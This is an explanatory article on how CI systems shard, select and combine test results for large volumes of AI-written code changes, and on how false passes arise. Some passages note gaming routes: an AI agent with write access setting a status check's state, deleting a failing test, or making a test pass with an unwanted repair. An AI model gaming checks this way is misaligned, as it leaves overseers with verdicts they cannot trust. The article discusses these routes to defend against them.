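# Checking many AI-written code changes in parallel: how the work is split, how pass and fail results are combined, and what a pass can hide

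## What has to be checked when AI agents submit thousands of code changes a day?

Parallel checking of code changes means running automated tests and other checks on many proposed edits to a piece of software at the same time, usually on many machines, and using the results to decide which edits to accept. Large software companies did this long before AI could program. Facebook (2014) described a main repository, the store that holds a project's files and their history, that took in thousands of edits a week. AI agents have since pushed the volume much higher. An agent is a program built on a language model that can edit files, run commands and submit its work without a person involved at each step. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

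Few companies work this way yet. In *Agentic Engineering Weekly for October 2–10, 2026*, Van Eyck (2026) uses that week's industry reports to contrast companies at the frontier, where agents now open more proposed changes than people do, with the median company, which pays twelve dollars for an AI seat.

### From proposal to merge

Almost every software organisation larger than a few people relies on a version control system, according to Google's book on software engineering. The system records each edit and lets many people work on the same code. The *main branch* is the shared version that new work starts from. A *change*, also called a pull request, is a proposed edit to the code that the team can accept or reject as a unit. Merging a change means adding it to the main branch.

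Arnaldi's *Astra vs. The Boys* describes a bug in the message queue of Effect, an open-source library for the programming language TypeScript. A sender that had been waiting for space in the queue could resume and deliver the same message more than once. To fix a bug like this, an agent copies the main branch into its own workspace, edits the queue's code and usually writes a *test*, a small program that runs part of the code and compares the result with the expected one. The test might fill the queue, make a sender wait, free one place and count how many times the sender's message arrives. It passes if the message arrives once and fails if it arrives more than once. The agent then submits the edit and the test together as a change.

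The submission sets off *continuous integration* (CI), the system that runs checks automatically whenever someone proposes or merges a change. CI starts a clean machine, copies the code onto it with the edit applied, and runs the new test along with the old ones. A *check* is any automated procedure that returns a result on a change. Tests are the most familiar kind, but others include compiling the code, static analysis, which examines code without running it, and review by an AI that reads the edit for faults.

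CI combines all these results into a *verdict*, a single decision to pass or fail the change. The *gate* is the point where a change stops unless its verdict is a pass. A change that passes is merged, and everybody's next edit starts from code that contains it.

The human role in this sequence varies. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, puts changes through layers of automated verification and AI review and asks for human approval according to risk. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (2026) describes a newer Anthropic product whose agents can review, fix and approve pull requests without a person, under policies the team has set. There is a strong incentive to remove human approval, since *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues,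 2026) found that human attention is now the bottleneck for agents' output inside the company.

A verdict can be wrong in two ways. A *false failure* rejects a sound change, for example because a test ran out of time on a slow machine. A *false pass* lets a faulty change through. Effect's maintainers merged a faulty fix from an agent and were lucky to catch it quickly, correcting it less than twelve minutes later. False failures tend to be found because whoever submitted the change has a reason to investigate the rejection. Nobody has the same reason to investigate a pass, so other people and agents build on the faulty code until someone notices the fault.

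### The results table

When several changes are waiting, their results fit into a table with a row for each change and a column for each check. The table below is invented, though its first three rows are partly based on repairs to Effect.

| Change | Compile | Queue tests | Cache tests | Static analysis | AI review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop the queue delivering a message twice | pass | pass | not run | pass | pass |
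| B: stop an interrupted refresh deleting newer cache entries | pass | not run | pass | pass | pass |
| C: remove a function that duplicates another | fail | not run | not run | not run | pass |
| D: make the queue faster | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |

Thirteen of the twenty cells read pass, two read fail and five read not run. The not-run results have different causes. CI skipped the cache tests for change A because nothing in A touches the cache. It could not run tests on change C because another file still calls the deleted function, so the code does not compile. The AI reviewer still passed C because it read the edit without building the code.

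Most of these cells do not depend on one another, so a CI system can divide the table among machines. One machine can check change A while another checks change B, or one can run the queue tests for every change while another runs the cache tests. In each row, the code has to compile before the tests run, but otherwise the order hardly matters. With enough machines, the whole table takes little longer than its slowest row.

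*Testing several rows at once* can take fewer runs. CI applies A, B and D to a single copy of the main branch and runs the queue tests on the combination. If the tests pass, one run has filled three cells. Here they fail because of D, but the team knows only that something in the group of three is at fault.

The gate has to return one verdict per change, so it needs a rule to *collapse the table to a verdict* for each row. Under the rule "reject on any fail", A and B merge and C and D do not. A merges even though its cache tests never ran, because the rule treats a missing result as harmless. The collapse also discards a lot of information, since five checks with three possible results each allow 3⁵, or 243, different rows, and the gate reduces them all to two outcomes. Once merged, a change that passed all five checks looks the same as one that passed a single check and skipped four.

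### Why volume multiplies the work

A person can read the table when there are four changes. Anthropic (2026) reported that it merged about 2,500 changes a day on average in May 2026 and "over 30,000 per day" as of September. *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring* (Rojas, 2026) treats the second number as a daily rate, as its wording suggests.

Anthropic's own chart shows that 30,000 merges was the total for the busiest day, not a daily average. The programmer Simon Willison republished the chart with a description in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026). Weekday merges begin at around 1,000 in January, climb to about 3,000 by late May and reach 6,000 to 8,000 by mid-July. They pass 10,000 a day by mid-August and stand at about 17,000 in early September, with a peak of 30,401 on September 9. Dividing that peak by 2,500 gives a twelvefold rise,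 but this compares one exceptional day with a monthly mean. Using the early-September level instead, the number of changes to check each day grew about sevenfold in a little over three months.

Counting merges also underestimates the number of rows in the table. Changes that never merge still need checking, and each revision of a change that does merge needs checking again because editing the code makes earlier results stale. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions one pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, yet that pull request adds at most one to the merge count.

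The load on CI has grown faster than the number of merges. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the volume of CI jobs, the separate pieces of work that the system hands to machines, rose 25-fold in six months. Merges rose only 17-fold over a longer period, from 1,000 a day in January to 17,000 a day in early September. The periods may not line up exactly, but each merged change probably required more jobs by the end than at the start.

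If *n* changes arrive in a day, each change needs *m* checks, and a check takes *t* minutes of machine time on average, the day's checks take *n* × *m* × *t* minutes of machine time. If a team's daily changes grow sevenfold and its test suite doubles, it has fourteen times as much checking to do. Adding machines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total machine time.

The two factors also reinforce each other. New code usually comes with new tests, so the test suite grows in proportion to the code base, as Chen points out in *Streamline your CI testing with Datadog Test Impact Analysis*. Each small change may then have to be tested against the whole suite. Suppose a project starts with 1,000 tests, every change adds one more, and every change runs them all. The first 1,000 changes need about 1.5 million test runs. The first 10,000 need about 60 million, which is forty times as many runs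 for ten times as many changes. In general, *N* changes that each add *k* tests to an initial suite of *m* tests require *mN* + *kN*(*N* + 1)/2 runs. The second term grows with the square of *N* and eventually becomes much larger than the first.

Agents can make *k* large. One of the changes to Effect fixed line endings in a documentation tool, and the agent that wrote it attached 90 test cases. A maintainer kept three. If the other 87 had stayed, they would have run again whenever anyone ran the full suite on a later change. Teams usually avoid this by running only the tests that a change could affect, but Anthropic had to patch its test selection service three times before it found a design that could handle the new volume.

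Even copying the code takes substantial resources. Willison quotes Anthropic's figure of about 25 million checkouts a day for CI, where a checkout is a working copy of the code for a job to run on. Dividing that figure by the number of changes merged per day in early September gives about 800 checkouts per change for the peak day and 1,500 for an ordinary day. A compressed copy takes up more than 25 gigabytes, so fetching each one in full would move over 600 petabytes a day. Anthropic built its own version control system partly to avoid this.

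Small projects also run out of capacity to check changes. In September 2026, Effect received 206 pull requests in three days, all from agents that one outside programmer, Kit Langton, was using to look for bugs with OpenAI's model Astra. On the second day the project used up its quota of machines on GitHub, the site that hosts it, and changes arrived faster than CI could process them until another company donated more capacity.

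Careful engineering can shorten the wait for CI. *CI is changing* (Galbraith, 2026) reports that the software company Linear quadrupled the number of tests it runs and still cut the wait for a pull request to about five minutes. This took a dozen separate improvements, from faster compilation to smaller checkouts. Galbraith's firm sells CI services, so it has an interest in calling CI the bottleneck of software engineering. But Anthropic, which has no such product to promote in its account, says that source control, builds and CI are now holding it back.

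### Candidates and contributions

AI systems also write large numbers of programs in a quite different setting, programming contests. DeepMind's AlphaCode 2 generated 77 million candidate programs for 770 submissions, or 100,000 per submission, by the count in Rickard's *Pushing 4.7M Commits an Hour*. The candidates for each submission were rival solutions to the same task, and the system kept one and discarded the rest.

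The changes to Effect were *contributions*. Each repaired something different. Langton opened 207 of them over two weeks, and the 195 that were merged now have to work together in one library. The more than 3,000 changes that Anthropic made in a two-week sprint to speed up its claude.ai website were also contributions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes*, notes that no one reported having to roll back, or withdraw, a change after it merged. This is encouraging, though a fault that nobody has noticed would not lead to a rollback.

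Both situations produce a results table, but errors have very different effects in each. A false failure does little harm among candidates, because another candidate will probably do as well, but among contributions it delays a repair that no other change in the table provides.

More candidates make a search for one right answer more likely to succeed, but more contributions also make a shared code base more likely to contain a fault. If 206 candidates each have a 1% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁶, or about 87%. With 206 independent contributions that each have a 99% chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are sound is 0.99²⁰⁶, or about 13%. Real faults are seldom independent, so neither figure is a forecast, but a 99% success rate, which would be superb in a search for one answer, still leaves a shared code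 base with a fault more often than not.

Contributions can also interfere with one another, whereas candidates can't, because only one is kept. Two changes may each work alone but break the program together. There are 21,115 possible pairs among 206 changes, and more than 144 million among 17,000, the number of changes on one ordinary day at Anthropic in early September. No team can test every pair. Changes to a shared code base are contributions, and much of the difficulty of checking them comes from these combinations.

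The same work can move from one situation to the other. In two cases, an Effect maintainer accepted an agent's finding but wrote a different fix, so for a while the project had two candidates for the same repair. Rickard expects this to become normal, with the best software teams discarding far more code than they merge. The winning candidate would then become a contribution, and the team would have to check it again alongside whatever else had merged during the search.

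## How is the checking divided among machines?

If a CI system gives one machine all the tests for a change, the change has to wait while that machine runs the entire suite. The payments company Stripe keeps about 50 million lines of Ruby in one repository, and its 1.2 million tests would take four months to run one after another. Stripe starts around 50,000 CI runs a week and wants each to finish in minutes, so it divides each run's tests among many machines.

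### A sharded run

Engineers call the division of tests among machines *test sharding*, and each machine's part is a *shard*. For change A, the repair to the message queue, CI first chooses the tests to run, either the whole suite or the part that the change could affect. It assigns each chosen test to exactly one shard, then starts a machine for each shard. Every machine sets up the same environment: a copy of the code with change A applied, the same versions of the language and libraries, and fresh copies of any databases that the tests need. The machines run their tests separately, and each reports the result and duration of every test it ran. A final job collects the reports and fills in the row for change A. CI keeps the durations to help divide the next run.

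Each machine needs to know which tests to run. With the service described in Depot's *Split CI test suites with historical timing data (beta)* (2026), every machine submits the same list of tests and receives a part that doesn't overlap with any other. With the Python test runner rstest, each machine works out the whole division without a central service, using a file of past test durations, and takes the part that matches its number. If two machines have different copies of that file, their parts can overlap or leave tests out, so rstest's developers recommend a separate check that every test ran.

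### Division by count and by duration

The simplest method gives each machine the same number of tests. The build tool Bazel numbers the tests, divides each test's number by the number of machines and uses the remainder to pick the machine, according to Tuist's *RFC*, a proposal that compares several tools. The CI service CircleCI can also split tests by past duration or file size.

Machines with the same number of test files can take very different amounts of time to finish. Suppose six test files take 9, 1, 2, 8, 3 and 1 minutes, in that order, and CI has three machines. Bazel's method gives the first machine the 9-minute and 8-minute files, so it needs 17 minutes, while the other two finish in 4 and 3. CI can instead divide the files by duration, assigning them from longest to shortest and giving each one to the machine with the least work so far. The machines then need 9, 8 and 7 minutes.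 The total testing time is still 24 minutes, but the wait drops from 17 minutes to 9, which is the shortest possible without splitting the 9-minute file.

Tuist (2026), which sells tools for building apps, illustrates the same effect with a 20-minute test suite split across three machines. The run takes 14 minutes with a split that engineers set by hand, and 7 minutes with one that software recalculates from recent test durations. Tuist adds that nobody rebalances a manual split until people complain.

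A new test has no past duration, so a tool has to guess how long it will take. When rstest has no timings at all, it divides the tests into groups with equal numbers of tests. The database company EdgeDB (2022) had tests that used about 60 different database setups, some of them slow to create, and dozens or hundreds of tests depended on each one. Spreading those tests across machines to even out the durations would have meant creating the same setup several times, so EdgeDB tried to keep tests that shared a setup on the same machine.

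Setup time also limits how much sharding helps. If a suite contains *T* minutes of tests and CI splits that time evenly among *k* machines, each needing *s* minutes of setup, the run takes *s* + *T*/*k* minutes and uses *ks* + *T* minutes of machine time. The table below uses *T* = 60 and *s* = 2.

| Shards | Wait (minutes) | Machine time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 62 |
| 4 | 17 | 68 |
| 12 | 7 | 84 |
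| 30 | 4 | 120 |
| 60 | 3 | 180 |

Going from 1 machine to 12 shortens the wait by 55 minutes and adds 22 minutes of total machine time. Going from 12 to 60 shortens the wait by only 4 more minutes and adds another 96 minutes of machine time.

The sales software company Close reached this limit. Its 17 machines took about 12 minutes to run the test suite, and half of that time went on setup or on waiting for overloaded machines (Rosenbaum, 2026, *Faster CI with Orchestrated Pytest Workers*). Each machine had to start its databases and the application, then spend over a minute listing every test before it could work out which ones to run.

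Close replaced the fixed division with a shared queue. One machine now lists the test files and groups them into batches while the others start their databases. Each of the others runs a batch and then takes the next one from the queue, so a slow batch holds up only one machine. The queue also made it practical to use spot instances, which are spare cloud machines that a provider rents out cheaply but can take back at any time. If the provider takes one back, another machine can pick up its work. Close runs 54 spot instances and two ordinary ones for about the price of the original 17 machines, and its 58,000 tests finish in about two and a half minutes.

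More than tripling the number of machines would also have sped up the old system, but only during the half of the wait spent running tests. That half would have shrunk from six minutes to about two, reducing the total wait to around eight minutes. By this rough estimate, the queue and the shorter setup account for the rest of the improvement.

### Linear's eight shards

*AI coding has made CI a bottleneck*, published in September 2026 by Linear, which makes project-tracking software, reports that the company uses eight shards to test its API, the interface that other programs use to reach its product. Linear's test suites nearly quadrupled from January, but the wait for a pull request fell from more than six minutes to just over five. Machine time per test fell by about half, so a full run now takes almost twice as much machine time as it did in January.

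Adding shards reduced the second of these gains. Linear's chart of machine time per test shows a spike when the company added them, which fits the formula above, since every new machine repeats the setup.

Many of the savings came from speeding up the work done before any test runs. All eight shards wait for small jobs that find out which files a change touches and whether the tests have already passed on the same inputs. Some of these jobs were copying the entire code base when they needed only a small part. After Linear limited what they fetched, the slowest dropped from 94 seconds to 20, and the median time for the job that detects changed files fell from 26 seconds to 8. Faster machines shortened jobs by another 34% on average, and a new compiler cut the time for checking types by 73%.

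According to Galbraith, Linear also balanced its shards and began loading a snapshot of the database's structure instead of replaying every past change to it. It increased the parallelism within its shards only after it had shortened setup. This order is sensible because each new shard adds only its setup time to the total machine time.

Even when tests are split evenly among machines, other checks may still delay a change. In GitLab's *ci*, an engineering issue about one of the company's own projects, three jobs determine the wait: a security scan, a check of the links in the documentation, and the integration tests, which test several parts of the software together. Splitting the tests more finely would barely shorten the wait if the other two jobs still took as long.

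Improvements like these can be temporary. LeadDev's *We halved our continuous integration pipeline* (2026) describes a team that made its CI 64% faster but had to repeat the work six months later because tests, merges and AI-assisted development had grown.

### Leaving tests out

*Test selection* reduces the total work by running only the tests that a change could affect. It uses a *dependency graph*, which links each test to the files it depends on. When a change edits a file, CI follows the links back from that file and runs the tests it reaches.

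Stripe builds the graph by using a small library to log every file that each test opens, including configuration files and templates. It found that reading the source code to see which files refer to which was unreliable for Ruby, where a program can decide which code to run while it is running. Stripe turns the logs into an index that lists, for each file, the tests that have opened it. When a new change arrives, CI computes a short fingerprint of every file and compares the fingerprints with those from an earlier run. It then uses the index to find the tests that have opened the files that differ.

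Stripe runs about 5% of its test suite for a change on average, but at least half of its CI runs use less than 0.5%, or fewer than 500 of its 100,000 test files. The average is much higher than the median because some changes trigger a very large share of the suite. For example, editing a file that the test runner loads before any test begins triggers every test. Stripe uses less than a tenth of the computing power it would need to run every test for every change.

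Selection leaves most of the row reading "not run". Treating those cells as harmless is safe only if the graph is complete, and there are several ways for it to fall short:

- Some of Stripe's tests search a directory for files. If a change adds a new file there, the index has no entry for it because no test has ever opened it. Stripe always runs these tests, along with any that failed last time.
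- Datadog's *Test Impact Analysis*, the manual for a commercial selection tool, warns that the default settings can't detect changes to libraries, compiler options, external services or data files. Users can name files that trigger the whole suite and tests that CI must never skip.
- OpenClaw's *Testing and CI* describes a gap in the tests of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Some of them start the whole program through a shared helper, and the graph reaches the helper but none of the code behind it. The maintainers write extra rules by hand to select these tests, and run the complete set once a day and before full releases.

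A handwritten rule closes only a gap that somebody has already noticed, so the daily full run is an important backstop.

Stripe says that test selection does not reduce safety, but it does not publish how many failures selection missed. Fallahzadeh, Rigby and Adams measured missed failures for a different selection method in *Contrasting Test Selection, Prioritization, and Batch Testing at Scale*. They simulated several ways of saving test time on about 285 million past results, most of them from Google Chrome. Their selection algorithm used past test results, with no dependency graph, to decide which tests to run. It cut the median wait by up to 96% and missed up to 55% of failures. These are the most extreme results they found, and a good dependency graph should miss far fewer failures, but they show that a selection method can save a lot of time and still miss about half the failures.

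Coding agents can also use the dependency graph while they work. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) presents an open-source tool that gives them this kind of information. The paper reports that agents using the tool resolved more issues and caused fewer *regressions*, which are failures in tests that used to pass.

At Anthropic, the service that selects which tests to run became the bottleneck, and three patches did not fix it permanently. Galbraith reports that the service was too slow for the new volume of CI jobs, so Anthropic often reran tests unnecessarily. He blames the service's architecture and considers test selection the right idea.

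A high volume of merges could cause needless reruns under a method like Stripe's. Stripe's CI compares a new change with the latest earlier run that has finished, so every file that other people have edited since that run also counts as changed. At 17,000 merges a day, the level Anthropic had reached by early September, a comparison point half an hour old is about 350 merges behind, and CI would select tests for all of those merges as well as for the new change. Limiting this waste requires an index that stays almost completely up to date while thousands of jobs consult it at once.

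### A container for each change

The other way to divide the work is to give each change its own environment. *SWE-Hub* (Qianfan Team, Baidu, 2026) describes a system that does this to produce training exercises for coding agents. The system inserts bugs into working software and keeps those that make at least one previously passing test fail, so it has to test a huge number of edits, nearly all of them deliberately faulty.

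Earlier systems of this kind often tested edits one at a time on a single copy of the code, restoring it after each test run. SWE-Hub puts every edit in its own *container*, an isolated environment with its own files that shares a machine with other containers. A central controller submits each edit as a job to Kubernetes, software that spreads containers across a cluster of machines. Each container starts from the same stored image of the code and its tools, with fixed limits on memory and processor use. It runs the tests, sends back the results and logs, and is then deleted. Nothing that one edit leaves behind, such as a half-built file or an altered setting, can affect another edit's test results.

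Starting a new container takes time, so SWE-Hub keeps a pool of prepared ones and reuses them, cleaning each after use. This weakens isolation slightly, because runs stay separate only if the cleaning removes everything.

If a container crashes, SWE-Hub can retry the edit or drop it. Dropping it is harmless for Baidu, which can generate another bug. For contributions to a shared code base, a dropped change would be a false failure, so a gate using this design would need to retry crashed jobs and distinguish crashes from real test failures.

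### Random samples

A team without a dependency graph can still avoid having every agent run the whole test suite by giving each one a random sample of the tests. Anthropic did this in a project where 16 agents wrote a C compiler. If each of 16 agents draws 10% of the suite at random and keeps the same sample throughout, the probability that at least one agent runs a given test is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. With 1% samples, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%.

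In a suite of 10,000 tests, about 1,850 would be in no agent's sample if each agent sampled 10% of the suite, and about 8,500 if each sampled 1%. Reaching 99% coverage would take 44 agents with 10% samples, or 459 with 1% samples.

These figures describe how many columns of the results table contain at least one result. The chance of catching a particular fault before it merges is much lower. If only one test can detect the fault in an agent's change, there is a 10% chance that the agent's sample includes that test. Once the change merges, the other 15 agents copy the fault into their own workspaces, and the chance that at least one of them runs the test is about 79%. Most faults of this kind would therefore be caught only after they reach the main branch, by an agent that did not cause them.

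Keeping the sample fixed helps each agent recognise its own regressions. The agent runs its sample before editing and again afterwards. If a test passed the first time and fails the second, and nothing else in the workspace has changed, the agent's edit is the likely cause. With a new 10% sample each time, only about a tenth of the tests in the second run would have a result from the first, and the agent couldn't tell whether failures in the rest were new.

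The drawback of fixed samples is that the same 1,850 tests stay unrun however long the agents work, whereas fresh samples would eventually reach nearly all of them. An occasional run of the full suite would cover the missing tests and still let every agent keep its sample.

### Faults that division introduces

Some tests give different results depending on what ran before them. Suppose one test creates a user account and the next logs in with it. Both pass when they run in order on one machine, but if CI sends them to different machines, the login test fails although the code is sound. Separating tests can also hide a real fault if a setting left behind by one test would have exposed it in the next. These problems are harder to diagnose when CI divides tests by duration, because tests can move between shards whenever the recorded durations change. A test may then start failing on an unrelated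 code change.

Tests that run at the same time can also interfere with one another. Most of Close's tests use real databases, and Rosenbaum notes that tests running at once on the same database can read each other's data. GitLab's engineers run most of their integration tests in sequence for this reason. Only 2 of the 119 integration test files allow parallel runs, compared with 84 of the 85 other test files in the same package.

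Giving each shard its own machine and database removes this conflict but takes more setup. Depot, Galbraith's company, recommends this for suites that have stopped getting faster on bigger machines because their tests all depend on one database. Linear allows some sharing to save time. It lets eligible tests reuse code that is already loaded in memory, along with any data that code holds, which is safe only if Linear is right about which tests are eligible.

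Separate machines may still have different environments. If one machine downloads a newer version of a library than the others, the combined results for that change come from two slightly different programs. Starting every machine from the same stored image, as SWE-Hub does, prevents this.

Machines can also fail for reasons unrelated to the change. After Linear moved to faster machines outside GitHub's network, some jobs hung while downloading the code. Linear now stops a stalled download after about 30 seconds and retries it. SWE-Hub tests each environment before using it, and accepts it if the tests finish and return readable results, whether they pass or fail. A missing library then shows up as a problem with the environment. If CI recorded it as a failed test, the gate would reject a sound change.

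## How do many results become one verdict?

When the shards have finished, a final job combines all the results for a change into one verdict. Two teams can get the same results for the same change and still reach opposite verdicts because they combine them differently. A stricter rule for combining results accepts fewer faulty changes but also rejects more sound ones.

### Combining rules

Suppose three checks look for the same kinds of fault, as three AI reviewers might. Each catches 70% of faulty changes and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, and their errors are independent. The table shows how often five rules for combining their results would give the wrong verdict.

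| Rule | Faulty changes accepted | Sound changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All three must pass | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| At least two of the three must pass | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| Weighted score: check 1 gives 2 points, checks 2 and 3 give 1 each, and a change needs 3 | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| Check 1 has a veto and the others only advise | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Any one pass is enough | 65.7% | 0.1% |

If all three checks must pass, a faulty change gets through only when every check misses it, which happens 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. But a sound change is then rejected if even one check fails it by mistake. The weighted score effectively gives check 1 a veto, because a change can't reach 3 points without the 2 from that check. Lowering the threshold to 2 points removes the veto but raises the share of faulty changes accepted to 36.3%. A team follows the last rule in the table whenever it runs one check up to three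 times and accepts the first pass.

Voting makes sense only for checks that examine the same thing. Change D in the results table failed only the queue tests, so a "four out of five" rule would allow it to merge even though the queue is broken. Passing the cache tests is no evidence that the queue works. Voting suits repeated AI reviews better, but the figures above hold only if the reviewers miss different faults.

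The usual rule for tests is that all must pass. *EVIACT* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on repairing bugs with an AI agent, writes this rule as a product of ones and zeros. A repair scores 1 or 0 on each of four conditions: it applies cleanly to the code, it compiles, it passes the tests for the bug, and it passes the full test suite. One zero makes the whole product zero, so the system can run the quickest checks first and stop at the first failure. The system solved 8.3 percentage points more of the bugs when it enforced these results than when it only showed them to the agent as advice.

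With a veto, one check can block a change whatever the others return. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (Huang, da Costa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Apache Yetus, a testing tool that came out of the open-source data project Hadoop. A change goes on to code review only after Yetus has tested it. A veto suits a check that rarely fails sound code, such as compiling, because each false failure blocks a sound change.

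### Meta's three checks

Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, describe an AI agent at Meta that repairs code after a test starts failing on the main branch. A bot notices the failure and passes the error messages to the agent, which edits the code and reruns the test until it has a repair to offer. The repair then has to pass three checks:

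1. The test that was failing now passes.
2. An AI judge, whose instructions include ten examples of acceptable repairs and ten of unacceptable ones, predicts that an engineer would accept this one.
3. CI builds the code and runs the tests for the relevant parts of the code base.

If all three pass, the repair goes to an engineer for review.

Meta added the judge because a repair can make a test pass in a way that engineers would not want in their code. To measure how well the judge worked, engineers labelled 244 of the agent's repairs, 57 as acceptable and 187 as unacceptable. The judge rejected 72 of the unacceptable repairs and accepted the other 115. It also rejected 11 of the acceptable ones.

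The judge's rejections were therefore right 87% of the time, but only 29% of the repairs it passed were acceptable. Without the judge, 23% of repairs would have been acceptable, so a pass added little information. Meta mainly wanted to spare its engineers some bad repairs, and removing 39% of them is useful for that. A team with no human reviewer would have only CI to stop the remaining 61% of bad repairs.

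From February to April 2025, 1,589 repairs passed all three checks. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and merged 405, about a quarter of the total. The unmerged repairs were not all faulty. Nobody reviewed 304 of them, and in a sample of 100 review comments, 47 concerned tests that were unreliable or that someone had already fixed. The merge rate therefore measures how often a repair was useful, which depends only partly on whether it was correct.

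Engineers also complained that some repairs just undid the change that had broken the test, so Meta added a check that fails a repair if it looks too much like a reversal. When a repair must pass every check, an extra check can only turn passes into failures, which may remove false passes but may also add false failures. This one could reject a repair when undoing the earlier change was the right answer.

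Meta also tested the agent on 123 past test failures. The version it later deployed fixed 42.3% of them in one attempt, and 58.5% when success in any of five attempts counted. Accepting any pass is more reasonable here than in a gate, because each attempt produces a new candidate repair. Rerunning a check on the same repair gives faulty code another chance to pass without improving it.

### Results that are neither pass nor fail

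The rules so far assume that every check returns a pass or a fail. For *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows*, Shah, Habib and colleagues (2026) collected 71,241 CI runs on pull requests from five AI coding agents. Of these, 61,837 had ended in success or failure. The researchers excluded the other 13% from their success rates, but a gate needs a rule for changes whose runs have neither result.

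GitHub's *Status checks* lists eight conclusions for a finished check: success, failure, neutral, skipped, cancelled, timed out, stale and action required. If a team makes a check *required*, nobody can merge a change into a protected branch until that check succeeds. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, skipped and neutral count as successes for this purpose. The effect of a skipped check depends on how it was skipped. In the table, a *workflow* is a set of jobs that GitHub starts together.

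| What happened | Effect on a required check |
|---|---|
| A condition in the job's settings told GitHub to skip the job | Counts as a success |
| GitHub skipped the job because an earlier job failed | May not block the merge |
| GitHub skipped the whole workflow because of a filter on file paths, a filter on branches or a commit message | Stays pending and blocks the merge |
| No result arrived | Blocks the merge |
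| The job timed out or someone cancelled it | Does not count as a success |

The second row is the most dangerous. Change C in the results table does not compile. If its test job waits for the compile job and the team requires only the test job, the failed compile causes GitHub to skip the tests, and C may then be free to merge. GitHub recommends the `always()` setting, which makes the later job run regardless of the earlier job's result.

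Teams can also let a job pass when one of its steps fails by setting `continue-on-error` on that step. According to GitHub's *Available contexts*, GitHub then records the step's "outcome" as failure and its "conclusion" as success. The job still satisfies a required check as long as nothing else in it fails.

The same setting can apply to a whole job. According to GitHub's *Workflow syntax*, a failure in that job then doesn't make the workflow run fail. This leaves open whether the failure would still block a merge if the job is a required check. A team that depends on the answer can find out by making the job fail on purpose.

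By default, GitHub cancels the remaining jobs in a group created from one definition as soon as one fails, so cancelled results are common. This saves machine time when all jobs must pass, because one failure already decides the verdict. But whoever wrote the change sees only the first failure and may need several rounds to find the rest. A job that hangs wastes more time, because by default GitHub stops it only after six hours.

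CircleCI, another CI service, made the opposite choice about skipped jobs. Its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* explains that the company had planned to report them as successes but dropped the idea, partly because changes could then bypass required checks. According to its *GitHub App Integration* announcement, CircleCI now reports nothing to GitHub for a skipped job, so a required check stays unsatisfied. This is safer, but it also blocks documentation changes that don't need the skipped tests.

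Anyone with write permission to a GitHub repository, which could include an AI agent, can set the state of any status check in it. Teams can prevent a false report by requiring the result to come from a particular app.

### A missing shard

Suppose CI divides 1,200 tests for change A into eight shards of 150 tests each. Seven shards finish and upload their reports. The cloud provider takes back the eighth machine before it can upload anything. The final job adds up the reports it finds:

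| Shard | Tests reported | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 1,050 | 0 |
| 8 | none | none |
| Total | 1,050 | 0 |

The total is "0 failures", so the change merges under the rule "reject on any fail". If the change broke one test, and that test was equally likely to be in any shard, the chance that it was in the missing shard was one in eight.

The final job went wrong because it counted failures, and neither a lost result nor a pass adds to that count. Counting passes would reveal the gap only if the job had the expected total of 1,200 to compare against. It can't get that total from the reports, because the missing report covered the last 150.

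The remedy is for CI to record, before the shards start, every test it has chosen for this version of the change. The final job then checks for one result per test on the list. If any test failed, it rejects the change. If a result is missing, CI runs that test again and holds the change until the result arrives. The list also exposes a shard that finishes with zero failures because a mistake in its settings kept it from finding any tests.

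The list should also include tests that CI left out on purpose, with the reason for each. Without those reasons, tests missing because a shard was lost would be hard to tell from the many that test selection leaves out.

The change under test should not be able to alter the list unnoticed. If CI builds the list from the agent's copy of the code, an agent that deletes a failing test also removes it from the list. Comparing the list with the main branch's list reveals the deletion, and a reviewer can then decide whether it was justified.

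On GitHub, a team can run each shard as a separate job and make the final job depend on all eight. The final job can then read each shard's result (success, failure, cancelled or skipped) and pass only if all eight succeeded. It also needs `always()`, because otherwise GitHub skips it when a shard fails, and the skipped job may not block the merge. With `always()` but no check of the shard results, the final job runs, adds up the seven reports it has and finds no failures.

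GitHub's required checks are also a fixed list of jobs, and a job that never reports a result blocks the merge. The drawback is that someone has to keep the list up to date. In *Is it possible to require all GitHub Actions tasks to pass*, a forum question, a user asks how to avoid naming every job and changing the settings each time the workflow changes. Making the final job the only required check solves this, provided that the final job checks the result of every shard.

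### False failures in a large suite

A *flaky test* can both pass and fail on the same code. It might depend on the network or on which of two operations finishes first. Even rare false failures add up when every test must pass. If a suite has 1,000 tests and each fails falsely 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, a sound change passes with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 10,000 tests, the probability is about 0.005%.

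Most failures in such a suite are not caused by a fault in the change. Suppose 5 out of 100 changes are faulty and the tests catch all 5. About 60 of the 95 sound changes also fail, so 92% of the rejected changes are sound.

The usual response is to rerun the tests that failed and accept the change if they now pass. A reliable test with a 0.1% false failure rate fails twice in a row once in a million times, so a sound change passes with probability 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. Rerunning adds very little work because a sound change has one false failure on average.

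Reruns also hide real faults that appear only some of the time. The double delivery in Effect's message queue, for example, may depend on timing. If a test detects such a fault in half of its runs, allowing one rerun lowers the chance of catching it from 50% to 25%, because the test has to fail twice. In general, if a test detects a fault with probability *q* and CI allows *r* reruns, the gate catches the fault with probability *q*^(*r* + 1).

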